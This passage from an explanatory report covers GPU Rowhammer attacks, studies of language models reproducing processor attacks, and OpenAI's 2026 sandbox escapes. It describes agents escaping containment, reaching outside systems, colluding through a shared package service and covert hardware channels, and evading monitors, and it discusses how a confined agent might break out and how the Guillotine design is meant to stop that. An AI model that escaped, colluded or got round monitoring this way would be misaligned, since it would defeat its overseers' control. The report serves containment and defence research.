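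The count on the same card rose about 7,000-fold in roughly a year. The early figures measured how well researchers could attack the memory, which was actually much more vulnerable. The advice to rely on ECC depended on those figures.

### What error correction can repair

The usual form of ECC can correct one wrong bit in a block of data, and can detect but not correct two. On these Nvidia cards, each block is probably 16 bytes long. Three wrong bits can look like a single error elsewhere in the block, in which case the memory changes a bit that was correct and passes on bad data without warning.

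This works well against random faults, which rarely hit the same block twice. But an attacker who causes enough flips will eventually get several in one block. Lin and colleagues produced roughly 190,000 flips across four types of card with ECC off, and found 387 blocks with two flips and two blocks with three. Only about 1 flip in 240 shared a block with another, but an attacker may need only one such block.

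They then turned ECC on. About once an hour, an RTX A6000 had an error that ECC could not correct, which stopped all work on the card until someone reset it. In a cloud, recovery can take up to 20 minutes. The team also gained administrator control of the host in an attack that took four days to prepare and less than two minutes to run. One route used a silent error and worked even with the IOMMU on. Another used errors the card had detected, which was possible because the card kept running briefly before shutting down, but this route only worked with the IOMMU off.

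The team tested the takeover with ECC on only one of the four types of card, the A6000, because the company renting out the other three gave customers no way to turn ECC on. Those customers could not have followed Nvidia's original advice to use it. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* reports that the takeover worked with ECC on all four types, which the experiments do not show.

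Similar attacks exist for ordinary memory. *ECC.fail* (Kamadan, Wang et al., 2025) demonstrated Rowhammer on DDR4 servers with error-correcting code (ECC) memory. ETH Zurich's security group, quoted in The Hacker News' *RowHammer Attack* (2025), said that the ECC inside DDR5 chips "does not stop RowHammer". Google thinks that designers never intended ECC as a security measure, and that encrypting memory does little against Rowhammer unless the system can check whether someone has altered the encrypted data.

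ECC still makes attacks slower and can reveal them. *Towards Remote Attestation of Microarchitectural Attacks* (2026) notes that an attacker's search for suitable weak cells causes errors that the system can detect. An administrator who saw a sudden rise in corrected errors could stop the job before the attack succeeded. But on Nvidia's cards, the corrected-error counter becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors. The cards also retire rows that have had uncorrectable errors, which can reveal an attack, but silent errors do not trigger retirement.

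Nvidia changed its guidance in August 2026. According to OSG (2026), a consortium that shares computing among researchers, the new guidance combines ECC, a working IOMMU, error monitoring and tighter control over who shares a card. OSG warns that ECC alone is not a complete mitigation and that a driver update will not fully fix the problem.

The published attacks do not work on every AI system. Lin and colleagues found no flips on several newer Nvidia cards, including the L4 and L40, or on the A30, a data-centre card with HBM2 memory. Many large models run on data-centre cards that also use HBM. These results suggest that the cards resist the attacks tested, but not that their memory is immune to Rowhammer. Other researchers have flipped bits in HBM2 chips with special test equipment, and the A6000 looked far safer in 2025 than it did a year later.

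An agent also needs to run its own programs on a graphics card to attack it this way. A sandbox for editing files or browsing websites doesn't need a card, but one for training or testing AI models usually does. If the card also held another model's weights, the agent might be able to damage them. Giving the agent its own card would remove that risk, but the host would still need protection from the card.

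### Counting every access

The most promising repair is per-row activation counting, now part of the DDR5 standard, which gives each row its own small counter. *PVAC* (2026) explains that a cell is safe as long as the memory refreshes it before neighbouring rows have been opened too many times. When a row's count gets too high, the chip alerts the rest of the system, which then gives the chip time to refresh that row's neighbours. Because every row has a counter, an attacker can't hide by using more rows than the chip can track.

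The method depends on setting the limit low enough to protect the weakest cells, and that limit has fallen as chips have become denser. A limit chosen only for Rowhammer may also not cover RowPress and ColumnDisturb, two other ways that activity in one part of a chip can disturb another.

Extra refreshes take time, and *JENGA* describes how an attacker could exploit counter-based defences to disrupt systems that must respond within a fixed time. Nazaraliyev, Zhang and colleagues had already turned a related defence on some graphics cards into a side channel in *Not So Refreshing* (2025). A defence that protects data from being changed can therefore make it easier to leak. For most operators, the defence would still be worthwhile, since a slow leak is less dangerous than losing control of the host.

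### Why installed memory stays exposed

These counters are part of the chip's circuits, so an update cannot add them to existing chips. Google says that current DDR5 systems support neither per-row counting nor any other robust defence, so new modules of the same kind would not help. According to the GPUHammer website, owners cannot replace a graphics card's memory separately because manufacturers solder it to the board.

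Owners can refresh memory more often, which gives an attacker less time. Particle News reports that tripling the refresh rate stopped Phoenix in tests, but reduced performance by about 8.4% and might make some machines unstable. *Безопасность за чужой счёт. AMD замедлила DDR5 ради защиты от гипотетической атаки* (Antipov, 2026) reported in October that AMD had slowed DDR5 memory to protect against Rowhammer. Users had already noticed the slowdown, although nobody had reported a real attack.

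Another option is to keep different customers' data in separate regions of the memory chips, so that one customer's activity cannot disturb another's data. *Siloz* (Loughlin, Rosenblum and colleagues, 2023) does this for virtual machines. It works with existing memory, but the hypervisor needs details of how the chips arrange their rows, which manufacturers often keep secret.

Replacing all the memory that relies on older defences will take years. In the twelve years since Kim and colleagues described Rowhammer, memory makers have sold two new generations of main memory with defences that researchers later defeated. Google expects upcoming versions of DDR5 and the next generation of phone memory to support per-row counting, but gives no date. A server bought without per-row counting in 2026 and kept for five years will still rely on the older defences in 2031.

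## Can an AI system find such flaws itself?

Human researchers found every hardware attack described so far, though some of them used automated tools. Some parts of this work are much harder than others, so whether an AI system could do it depends on the part.

The easiest task is reproducing a published flaw by getting a known attack to work on a chip that has the flaw. Measuring a leak takes more judgement. Someone supplies the tools and a question, such as whether one program's activity affects the guesses a processor makes for another, and the system has to design experiments to answer it. Finding a new variant of a known kind of flaw means getting data across a security boundary by a route nobody has reported. VUSec has done this repeatedly with Spectre. Finding a new class of flaw means discovering that something everybody considered harmless can leak or corrupt data, as happened with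 Meltdown and Spectre.

Language models have reproduced published attacks and measured hidden properties on real processors. As far as public reports show, none has found a new processor flaw. But older automated tools have found new variants, and language models have found serious flaws in firmware and in the software that keeps programs apart.

### Automated search without language models

Kocher and colleagues concluded in 2018 that instruction sets would have to specify what a processor may reveal. Oleksenko, Fetzer and colleagues (2022) built *Revizor*, which Microsoft now maintains, to test processors against such specifications. The user writes a contract specifying what the processor may reveal while it runs a program. Revizor then generates short random programs and runs each one on the chip with different sets of secret data. If the cache traces differ where the contract requires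 them to match, the chip has violated the contract.

This turns Goguen and Meseguer's definition of non-interference into an experiment, and it works on a chip whose design the tester can't see. On Intel processors, Revizor rediscovered Spectre and microarchitectural data sampling without a description of either, and found several previously unknown variants. But the early version ran each test on one side of a security boundary, so it could show that a chip revealed more than it should, but not that one customer could steal another's data.

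*Enter, Exit, Page Fault, Leak* (Oleksenko, Solt and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to the boundaries between virtual machines, between processes, and between programs and the kernel, testing six Intel and AMD processors. The tests exposed four new leaks and many known ones, with only two false alarms. AMD called the resulting group of flaws Transient Scheduler Attacks and rated none above medium severity. Automation had made the search faster, but the repair still required the usual coordination between companies, and the paper stayed under embargo until July 2025, when AMD published its own account and fixes.

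These leaks were new variants across real boundaries, and the tool found them without a theory of how the chips worked. People still had to choose which boundaries and instructions to test, decide what counted as a leak, and work out why a suspicious test program behaved as it did.

Random testing has also found at least one flaw that was easy to exploit. Ormandy (2023), a researcher at Google, used random testing to discover *Zenbleed* in AMD's Zen 2 processors. The flaw let a program read data that other programs had left in the vector registers, including programs in other virtual machines, at about 30 kilobytes per second from each core.

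*AutoCAT* (Luo, Xiong and colleagues, 2023) used reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error to earn a higher score. In a guessing game, one program held a secret and the learner scored points for guessing it from cache timings. The learner found a new attack that evaded one type of detector and, on real processors, leaked data up to 71% faster than the best comparable attack. People had chosen the shared hardware component, written the rules of the game and placed the secret, so AutoCAT found a better way to use a known channel. AutoCAT is now mainly of historical interest, but it showed early on that a learning system could improve on expert designs in this field.

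All these tools can detect only what their designers set them to monitor. A tester that compares cache traces would never have found Rowhammer, because the damage appears in the memory chip.

### What language models have done on processors

Language models might need less of this preparation, since they can read papers and write their own test programs. In *uGen*, Dipta, Tiemann and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models could write working versions of published attacks. The tests covered a version of Spectre and a cache-timing attack from 2006, on several types of processor. The best success rates were 100% for Spectre (Claude Sonnet 4) and 80% for the cache attack (Qwen3-Coder, an open model). Producing a working program could cost as little as $1.25 and take less than four minutes.

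Those rates depended on a lot of help. The system compared the models' failed attempts with correct, annotated versions of each attack, then gave the models notes on what they tended to get wrong. In one comparison on an ARM processor, a single Qwen3-Coder agent that could run programs and measure the chip, but had no notes, failed in all ten attempts. With the notes it succeeded in five, and the full system succeeded in seven. Dipta and colleagues counted an attempt as successful if it recovered at least half of the secret.

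Zero successes in ten attempts doesn't prove that the model was incapable, since an agent that succeeds a quarter of the time would still fail all ten about one time in 18. The three models also date from May 2024 to July 2025, and current ones would probably do better. But the test only measures whether a model can reproduce a known attack, because notes of this kind can exist only for attacks that somebody has already worked out.

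*ProcReverser* (Lyu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an AI system could measure hidden properties of a processor that matter for Spectre attacks. The test had 26 questions, such as whether the traces of one program's branches survive a switch to another program. The system received a question, the form the answer should take and access to a machine, and had to design the experiments itself. It ran on GLM-5.3-Flash, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI.

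The team could score only the questions with known answers: 16 for the XuanTie C910, a commercial chip that uses the open RISC-V instruction set, and 20 for a simulated processor. The system tried each question five times. It was right in 81.3% of attempts on the real chip and 83.0% on the simulator. At least one of the five attempts was right for 15 of the 16 questions on the real chip and for all 20 on the simulator. These higher figures overstate how well the system would work in practice, because someone studying an unfamiliar chip would have no known answers to show which of the five reports was right.

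Much of the C910's design is public, so the model may have seen some of the answers in training. Memory is unlikely to explain the simulator results, because the team changed the simulated processor's settings and hid them from the system. The similar scores suggest that it was learning from experiments. Lyu and colleagues do not list a new flaw among the study's contributions.

Both systems had trouble judging their own results. In *uGen*, the agent working alone often blamed the processor's defences or random noise when the fault was in its own program. *ProcReverser* sometimes settled on one explanation before ruling out others, and its designers had to add a mandatory evidence check.

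*Rethinking Side-Channel Analysis* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is the study that comes closest to discovery, though it did not attack processors directly. It tested whether a system called SCAgent could find new side channels on iPhones. An iPhone app can't see what other apps are doing, but it can request general information about the device from the operating system. SCAgent found 39 previously unreported ways to use such information, across 24 software interfaces. The signals identified which of 100 apps was open with 98.1% accuracy, and which of 100 websites someone was visiting with 96.7%.

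SCAgent started from a list of channels that earlier researchers had published, so the team repeated the test without those channels. Accuracy fell only to 95.0% for apps and 90.1% for websites. The main tests used old versions of iOS, but in a smaller test on a recent version, accuracy was still 82.0% for apps and 96.5% for websites. Xu and colleagues reported the channels to Apple in January 2026.

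These were new variants across a real boundary between apps. Xu and colleagues treated language models as "fallible hypothesis generators" and used separate checks to reject proposals that didn't work. They deliberately left out attacks that measure the processor's internal parts, which they say would need new measurement methods and new ways to handle noise.

Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's isolated red-team AI agents built a hidden CPU cache channel* reports that agents in separate microVMs communicated through shared hardware. This counts as reproducing a known kind of attack, because researchers have published examples of covert channels between virtual machines since 2009.

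| Work | Language model | Ability shown | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oleksenko and colleagues (2025) | No | New variants across a boundary | Four new leaks on six processors |
| Ormandy (2023) | No | New variant across a boundary | About 30 kilobytes per second from each core |
| AutoCAT (2023) | No | New variant within a known channel | Up to 71% faster than a comparable attack |
| Dipta and colleagues (2026) | Yes | Reproduction | Success rates of up to 100% and 80% |
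| Lyu and colleagues (2026) | Yes | Measurement | 81.3% of answers right on a real chip |
| Xu and colleagues (2026) | Yes | New variants, in phone software only | 39 unreported channels |

### Flaws in firmware and open-source software

Language models have a much stronger record of finding flaws in software. The Hacker News' *Google and Anthropic AI Found an 18-Year-Old UEFI Flaw* (2026) describes a flaw in EDK II, the open-source code that most hardware makers use to build their firmware. Firmware is the software that runs first when a computer starts. The faulty code dates from April 2008. An attacker who could reach a machine over the network while it was starting could take control before the operating system loaded. The project that maintains EDK II rated the flaw's severity 9.5 out of 10.

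Google's firmware security team found the flaw in May 2026 with a review system built on the company's Gemini models. Google's engineers then built a working demonstration in the laboratory. In early September, an unreleased Anthropic model found the same flaw from the code alone, without crash reports or testing tools. The model also wrote a fix, which Anthropic's researchers checked before it went to the maintainers.

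The flaw was new but of a familiar kind, so it corresponds to a new variant. According to The Hacker News, the package containing it had lacked a designated maintainer since mid-2023. Researchers had still examined the package, and published nine other flaws in it in January 2024.

Anthropic's model found the flaw before Google's discovery was made public in the advisory of 22 October. As with Spectre, a second group reached the same result within months, and a hostile group with a capable model might have done so too. The risk continued after publication because each hardware maker has to build the fix into its own firmware. Anthropic's *Finding and fixing an 18-year-old vulnerability in server firmware* (2026) warns that the fix could take months to reach machines in use.

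Anthropic also publishes a running count of the flaws its models have found in open-source software. By 2 November 2026 the models had produced 37,966 candidate flaws. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of these and confirmed 94.2% as real. Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws in 680 projects. It knew that maintainers had patched 629 of these flaws, or about one in eight.

Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports straight to maintainers without the outside review, and it acknowledges that some may be false alarms. The reviewers' figure also counts real flaws that someone had already reported and ones that maintainers may decide not to fix. Even so, the models clearly find flaws faster than people can check them, and Anthropic describes human review as the bottleneck.

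The security company VulnCheck examined the published findings and identified 18 that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. It expects more such cases as unreported findings get older.

Several entries on Anthropic's list are flaws in software that keeps programs apart. A high-severity flaw in Amazon's Firecracker could corrupt memory on the host, and a medium-severity flaw in runc, which Docker uses to start containers, could allow changes to the host's files. Two more flaws, in the Linux kernel, could give an ordinary program administrator control. An agent that can find flaws like these has less need to attack the processor.

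Chip makers have also been publishing more flaws. The research group Epoch AI found a spike in severe flaws disclosed by 21 large organisations, including Intel, AMD and Nvidia, and thinks this is almost certainly partly because flaws have become easier to find. But chip makers also publish flaws in their drivers and firmware, so the spike does not show that anyone is finding processor flaws faster.

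### How far the record in software carries over

No one appears to have publicly credited a language model with discovering a new processor flaw. *New Spectre v2 Variant Exposes Intel, AMD, Arm CPUs to Data Leaks* (Kovacs, 2026) credits VUSec's researchers with discovering Branch Target Reuse, which became public in September. The lack of a credited case is only modest evidence that models can't find such flaws. Researchers don't have to say when they use AI, and a flaw that a model found in early 2026 could still be under embargo, as Downfall was for almost a year.

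There are good reasons to expect the skill to carry over. Many processor experiments are quick and need no special equipment. At the lowest price *uGen* reports, a thousand working attack programs would cost $1,250. Persistence has also mattered in this field before. Fogh tried Meltdown without success in the same year that others made it work. A system that could try hundreds of versions of a doubtful idea overnight might have kept going after that failure.

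Positive results are also easy to check without trusting the model. A tester can put a secret on one side of a boundary and see whether the attack recovers it from the other. Failure is much harder to interpret, because the chip may be safe or the attack program may be wrong. Lipp and colleagues faced this problem when Meltdown failed on AMD's processors. The agent in *uGen* often got such cases wrong, and a search that gives up too early will miss real flaws.

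An AI system could also draw on the published literature, which is large and often includes working code. Several important attacks combined facts that were already public. L1TF Reloaded, for example, combined two known flaws, and a model could check many such combinations.

Part of that attack was also ordinary code reading, because VUSec had to search the Linux hypervisor's source for a usable piece of code. A model that can find an 18-year-old flaw by reading firmware seems well suited to that task. It also seems well suited to finding flaws like VMScape and Branch Target Reuse, where the processor already offered a defence but software developers had missed a place that needed it. Language models will therefore probably find their first new variants among attacks that depend partly on the victim's software.

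The main argument that an AI system cannot find such flaws itself is that nobody outside the manufacturer can read a processor's design the way a model reads open-source code. EDK II and every project on Anthropic's list are open source, while Intel and AMD keep their designs secret. The Phoenix attack on DDR5 memory required detailed knowledge of a defence that SK Hynix had never documented. *ProcReverser* shows that a model can recover some hidden properties by experiment, but the model was given questions that specified what to look for, which is easier than discovering that an unknown part exists.

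Chip makers keep their full designs secret, which gives them an advantage if they choose to use it. They could use their own models to analyze the designs, much as others do with firmware. Lyu and colleagues mention several systems that already use language models to look for security flaws in a chip's design files. It is not publicly known whether Intel or AMD does this on a large scale.

Noise seems a smaller obstacle. *ProcReverser* did almost as well on a real chip as on a simulator, and L1TF Reloaded worked on Google's cloud despite a high error rate by repeating its readings.

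Access to many different chips matters more. Settings that worked on one type of processor in *uGen* failed on another, and researchers may learn little about one generation from an attack on the previous one. For most processor attacks, though, remote access is enough. The agents in *ProcReverser* ran on a desktop computer and sent their tests to other machines over a network, and VUSec attacked Google's and Amazon's clouds from rented virtual machines. Rowhammer is harder because even two memory modules of the same model have different weak cells. A company or government could buy as many modules as it wanted, but an agent working alone would have only the memory it was running on.

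An agent trying to leave its own sandbox needs a flaw in only one machine, so the variety of chips in use doesn't hinder it, and it can run its experiments on that machine. But it has no second machine to learn on, it may lack accurate clocks or a partner on the other side of the boundary, and a mistake could crash the host or attract attention. Someone who uses a model to search for flaws on their own equipment faces none of these limits and would probably find a new variant well before a confined agent could. The agent might then only need to reproduce it.

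It is hardest to predict whether an AI system could find a new class of flaw. A model trained on what experts wrote before 2018 would probably have learned their mistaken belief that the work a processor discards is harmless. Horn and the Graz team doubted that Meltdown would work but tested it anyway. Random testers such as Revizor don't rely on such beliefs, but they monitor only the signals people choose. A language model that used such a tool and chose new signals itself would combine the strengths of both, but none of the 2026 studies tried that.

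## How AI developers changed their containment in 2026

OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models twice in 2026 after agents escaped their sandboxes. Both times the cause was software or its configuration. Shared hardware came up only in October, when OpenAI tested the stronger sandboxes it had since built.

### What OpenAI's sandboxes relied on

On 1 July 2026 Abhishek Bhardwaj, an OpenAI engineer, gave a public talk about running code written by AI agents. According to the technology news site The Stack, Bhardwaj argued that microVMs were clearly better than containers or gVisor. An attacker who takes over gVisor might then attack the host's kernel, but an agent that controls a microVM's own kernel still has to get through the virtualization software. Bhardwaj claimed only that this made escape much harder, not impossible, and put security ahead of speed.

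OpenAI's own research environment still used containers. In its technical report of 26 August, OpenAI described a separate container for each run, a virtual machine around the test sandbox, and separate controls on what the container could reach over the network. Some runs had no internet access, while others could read web pages through a controlled cache. Many runs also needed to install software packages, so OpenAI ran a package service on its own network so that containers did not need to contact public sites directly. But many runs shared this service, and it needed its own internet access to fetch packages.

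### The July incident

On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that agents taking a cybersecurity test had reached outside systems, including those of the AI company Hugging Face. The weak point was a shared package service rather than the processor.

OpenAI had tested and validated the sandbox beforehand, according to *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026). But it had turned off some safeguards to measure everything the models could do. It also had monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works, but did not run them on these tests.

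Staff had seen signs of trouble since late May. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and the on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July OpenAI took the package service offline and began fixing the flaws it knew about. Cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July with the repaired service, and the incident began the next day. The repair was a narrow fix that left a shared service with internet access within reach of the sandboxes. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on 19 July, six days after the intrusion into Hugging Face ended.

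Jason Keirstead, chief technology officer of LangGuard AI, told The Stack that the sandboxes had never needed such a service, because a person or a separate agent could have fetched the packages and put them in a read-only location. He added that high-security tests commonly use a data diode, a device that lets data through in only one direction. OpenAI did not answer The Stack's questions. It later reported that its controls had balanced security and usefulness as it understood the threat at the time. Fetching packages on request would have slowed large training runs, but a read-only store would have removed the sandboxes' path to the service.

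### The first pause

In its research clusters, OpenAI first stopped its frontier models from running code or using tools with internet access. It then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. It also delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run, which was still on hold in late August.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, lists the first changes to the company's infrastructure. OpenAI removed shared services that might be vulnerable and reduced programs' permanent permissions. It also required stronger sandboxes for all model-written code and for other software that a model's output might compromise.

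According to the technical report that followed, high-risk or untrusted code now had to run in sandboxes based on virtual machines, which brought the rules closer to what Bhardwaj had recommended eight weeks earlier. Each sandbox had two independent sets of network controls, one at the sandbox itself and one in the wider cluster. The design allowed for an agent taking over any single program, service or machine through an unknown flaw. Amazon had reasoned the same way when it removed guests' memory from its hypervisor's map.

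OpenAI also extended its monitoring, aiming to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour. For the most serious alerts, staff then had 30 minutes to establish that it was a false alarm, and otherwise had to pause the run. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the model activity it covered. Cloud companies had declined to accept a similar overhead for complete protection against L1TF, but unlike OpenAI, they had not just had a real incident.

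### The second pause

Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, reported that an agent gained unauthorised internet access on 20 September through a gap in OpenAI's network controls, about a month after the company announced its new protections.

The August design was meant to stop an agent that took over one component from reaching the internet. In September the problem was a component OpenAI had misconfigured. A second layer should also catch that kind of error if it is independent of the first. OpenAI had described much of the August work as unfinished, so the second layer may not have covered the September run.

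Monitoring worked better than containment in this incident, but it did not stop the run. According to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026), the system flagged the breach within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed. The model ran for another two and a half hours, far longer than the 30 minutes OpenAI had allowed its staff to decide whether to pause. An alert limits the damage only if something reliably acts on it.

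OpenAI stopped its most capable models again, this time for 11 days. It resumed training on 1 October.

### Offline training and the October tests

OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, describes offline training environments with several layers of isolation around them. Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI cuts live internet from all frontier model training* that the models now browse and search a stored copy of the web. This resembles Keirstead's suggestion for software packages, because the agent already has the material and no reason to contact anything outside. OpenAI plans to keep training offline until it has better safeguards. It acknowledged that full isolation is not yet possible because it needs some outside connections to run and monitor the tests.

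The company then had teams of its strongest models attack the new boundaries by trying to reach the internet, cross internal security lines and pass messages between tasks that should have been separate. The exercise used hundreds of billions of tokens, the fragments of text that language models process. Some agents escaped from microVMs by exploiting software flaws. OpenAI also reported in October that agents could signal between separate virtual machines through shared hardware.

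OpenAI sent fixes for the software flaws to the affected projects, including the Linux kernel, gVisor, Docker's Moby project and Kata Containers, which runs containers inside small virtual machines. Many other companies build their sandboxes from the same software, so the fixes probably improved their containment too. An agent with similar skills could also have found those flaws in their sandboxes.

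Constantin mentions only new monitoring for the signals through shared hardware. Such monitoring has a poor record, since Google's and Cloudflare's detectors both missed the attacks researchers tried on the companies' services.

Such a covert channel cannot carry data out of the cluster if none of the machines sharing the hardware has an internet connection, but it can let supposedly independent agents cooperate. Agents in separate runs had already cooperated through the package service, where they left one another messages and pooled what they had learned. A slow hardware channel could serve the same purpose. At the 0.2 bits per second that Ristenpart and colleagues achieved in 2009, it would carry 90 bytes in an hour, enough for a password or the answer to a test question.

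### Why software failed before hardware

In both July and September, ordinary software or its settings gave the agents a way out, so they did not need to spend hours measuring a processor. *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (Dinaburg, 2026) reported that in Trail of Bits' August test, an OpenAI model repeatedly escaped a virtual machine through software flaws. Its attempt to use hardware flaws was too unreliable, even with the host's processor defences off.

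The failures appeared in this order partly because of where people looked. In October OpenAI told its agents to pass messages between isolated tasks, and they found a way through the hardware. The July agents had no such instruction and could already communicate through the package service. If an earlier agent had used a hardware channel, OpenAI might not have noticed, because it added monitoring for such channels only after the October tests. Still, the simplest explanation is that software offered easier routes and closing them made the hardware worth trying.

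The hardware failure was also the mildest kind possible. The October agents were set up to cooperate, which is much easier than reading or altering an unwilling victim's memory. AI developers in 2026 therefore had good reason to fix shared services and network settings first. But a developer that has done so and wants its agents to stay independent of one another can no longer leave processor isolation to others.

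### How much rests on the companies' own accounts

Besides the failures at OpenAI, agents broke out of containment at Meta and at Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, according to Axios' *AI agents have a history of escaping tests* (2026). On 9 October Anthropic cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations, according to Constantin. OpenAI has published far more detail about its own failures than these accounts give, but most of what outsiders know about its sandboxes still comes from OpenAI.

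Some of that account is easy to believe because it embarrasses OpenAI, which admitted that staff had missed warnings, that its monitors had not covered the tests and that its August controls had left a gap. Its reassuring claims need more caution. OpenAI wrote that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. But it had improved those monitors using what it learned from that breach, so the result does not show how well they would catch an unfamiliar attack. In October it said that the agents had found no easy way out that its monitors would miss, but only OpenAI could check this. The company itself expects future models to find flaws it doesn't know about.

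OpenAI hired the security firm CrowdStrike to check its main findings about the July incident. It also let two staff members of METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from the AI safety group Redwood Research work on its premises for a total of six days. They looked mostly at the week from 7 to 13 July and studied how the models behaved more than how the sandboxes worked. METR stated that OpenAI had redacted nothing important to METR's conclusions, except where its report noted otherwise. The visit was long enough to test OpenAI's account of that week but too short to examine all its infrastructure.

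Kahn reports that the research firm Transluce later found evidence of another possible incident on 19 and 20 September, which OpenAI had not confirmed when Kahn wrote. In October, two other outside groups, METR and Redwood, announced that they had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. These findings came after two pauses and months of repairs, which is a good reason to want outside testing before a company declares its sandboxes secure.

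In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, OpenAI wrote that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The proposal is modelled on the safety cases used in aviation and nuclear power, which are structured arguments from evidence that a system's risks are acceptable. OpenAI calls this an aspiration for now. A safety case for a sandbox would have to list the hardware shared by supposedly separate agents and give evidence that signals through it are too slow or too easy to detect to matter. Outsiders would need access to the machines to check that evidence.

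## Guillotine and other designs that reduce shared hardware

If agents share less hardware, a safety case has fewer shared parts to list. Most of the defences described so far leave a part shared, then clean it or restrict its use. A few designs, ranging from dedicated servers to a new kind of processor, instead give each side its own part.

*Guillotine* (Mickens, Radway and Netravali, 2025) is the most far-reaching of these proposals. It describes a hypervisor for AI models dangerous enough to threaten humanity, along with the chips, shutdown equipment and laws the hypervisor would need.

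### The model as attacker

In Guillotine's threat model, the attacker is a trained model answering requests, and it might escape by accident or on purpose. Mickens and colleagues worry particularly about a model that studies its sandbox to learn how to get out, and one that rewrites its own code to become more capable. They trust the chips, the hypervisor, the shutdown equipment and the system that detects misbehaviour. They only partly trust the human administrators, because a model might manipulate them.

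Guillotine puts the model itself inside the sandbox, unlike OpenAI's and AISI's sandboxes, which hold only the programs an agent runs.

A cloud company worries that a guest virtual machine could steal secrets from the traces the hypervisor leaves in a shared core. Mickens and colleagues, who designed Guillotine, also worry that a model could use these traces to work out how its sandbox operates. Software alone can't remove all the traces, so they want engineers to design the processor, memory, devices and hypervisor together.

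### What Guillotine separates

Guillotine runs the hypervisor and the model on separate, dedicated cores. Each group of cores has its own caches and memory, and no wires connect the model's cores to the hypervisor's memory. Guillotine therefore does not need the address translation that L1TF bypassed to protect the hypervisor's data, because speculative execution on a model core cannot reach that data.

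The hypervisor's cores can pause a model core, read its memory, run it one instruction at a time or switch it off. They can also clear its caches and predictors. This is useful even if the core runs only the model, because the model could otherwise hide information in them during an inspection and recover it afterwards.

The hypervisor can also prevent the model's cores from creating new executable code. This is meant to stop a model from rewriting itself, but it would also stop a coding agent from compiling and running programs on those cores. The agent would have to run them on another machine, which would need its own sandbox.

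The model cannot use a network, disk or graphics card directly. It writes each request into a small region of shared memory, and a hypervisor core checks the request before carrying it out. That region is still a possible side channel, because the model could use its cores' own timers to time the hypervisor's replies, and the design does not require replies to take a fixed time.

Graphics cards are a larger problem because they do most of a model's calculations. GPUBreach showed that a program on a card could take over the host. Guillotine's hypervisor would check requests to the card, but it would also need a way to keep a compromised card from accessing the hypervisor's memory.

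Mickens and colleagues also leave open how Guillotine would decide which requests are safe, treating the misbehaviour detector as a black box that someone else will supply. In OpenAI's July incident, agents got out through a package service they were supposed to use. A Guillotine hypervisor could have logged every request to that service, but it would have stopped the agents only if the detector had recognised what they were doing.

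### Physical shutdown

Guillotine has six levels of isolation. The first is normal operation, in which the model can send and receive data under the hypervisor's control. The second adds restrictions or extra logging, and the third cuts off all inputs and outputs but leaves the model's cores on for inspection. The fourth cuts the machine's power and disconnects its cables. The fifth damages the cables so that someone has to replace them. The sixth destroys the machine and the equipment around it, for example by fire or flooding.

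Seven administrators control these levels. Any three can tighten isolation, but loosening it takes five. A model would therefore have to win over five administrators either to get its restrictions lifted or to block a shutdown. But the rule also lets any three order the destruction of the hardware, and an operator might reasonably want to require more votes for an irreversible step.

The hypervisor and the administrators' console also exchange regular signals, and the system goes offline if either stops receiving them. The hypervisor can tighten isolation by itself but cannot loosen it.

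Other researchers would build controls into the AI chips. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes spreading thousands of small security blocks through each chip, so that disabling a few would not defeat the switch. Each chip would have to send out about 10 kilobytes of data, which could worry operators of disconnected data centres because it creates another route out of the facility. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) argues that switching off a whole chip is too disruptive when nobody is sure a model is dangerous, and proposes slowing selected work instead. Neither method would stop a leak through shared hardware, but both could limit what a model does after it escapes.

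### What researchers have built

Mickens and colleagues presented the Guillotine design at a 2025 workshop, without a chip, working software or measurements. They expect Guillotine to raise the cost of running a model, but nobody knows how much slower a model would run if every request to a graphics card had to pass through the hypervisor. Mickens and colleagues want laws to require such hypervisors for the riskiest models and to reduce the liability of companies that use the hypervisors.

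They also called their discussion speculative because they believed no AI yet matched human reasoning. The escapes at OpenAI a year later make the threat less speculative. But those agents exploited ordinary software and network settings, so the escapes don't show that developers need Guillotine's special processors.

Parts of the design have precedents. *MI6* (2018) describes a processor that gives protected code its own core, memory range and share of the cache. *Citadel* (2023) builds on it with 64 memory regions that a small, trusted program assigns to different users. That program can reach all memory, so both designs turn off speculation while it runs. Engineers have also proved a small kernel, seL4, correct. But chips usually take years to design and manufacture, and developers need better isolation sooner.

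### Simpler ways to share less

Developers could adopt several simpler measures on existing machines, although time protection needs new chips to work completely.

| Measure | What it separates | What agents may still share | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dedicated machine for each agent | Processor and memory | Network and outside services | Idle servers |
| Separate cores for guests and hypervisor | Caches, predictors and buffers inside each core | Larger caches, memory chips | Fewer guests per server |
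| Time protection | Traces left in cores and caches | Memory connections and chips | Usually a few percent of speed, plus idle cores |
| Disconnected network | Sandbox and outside world | All hardware inside the host | No live data or services |

In 2009, Ristenpart and colleagues recommended dedicated machines to cloud customers. Giving each agent its own machine prevents agents from attacking or signalling to each other through a shared processor or memory chip. But an agent could still attack the host's software, so the host should hold no valuable keys. A whole server for each agent is also expensive, since the sandbox may sit idle while the model generates its next action. A developer could save money by putting agents that are allowed to cooperate anyway on one machine.

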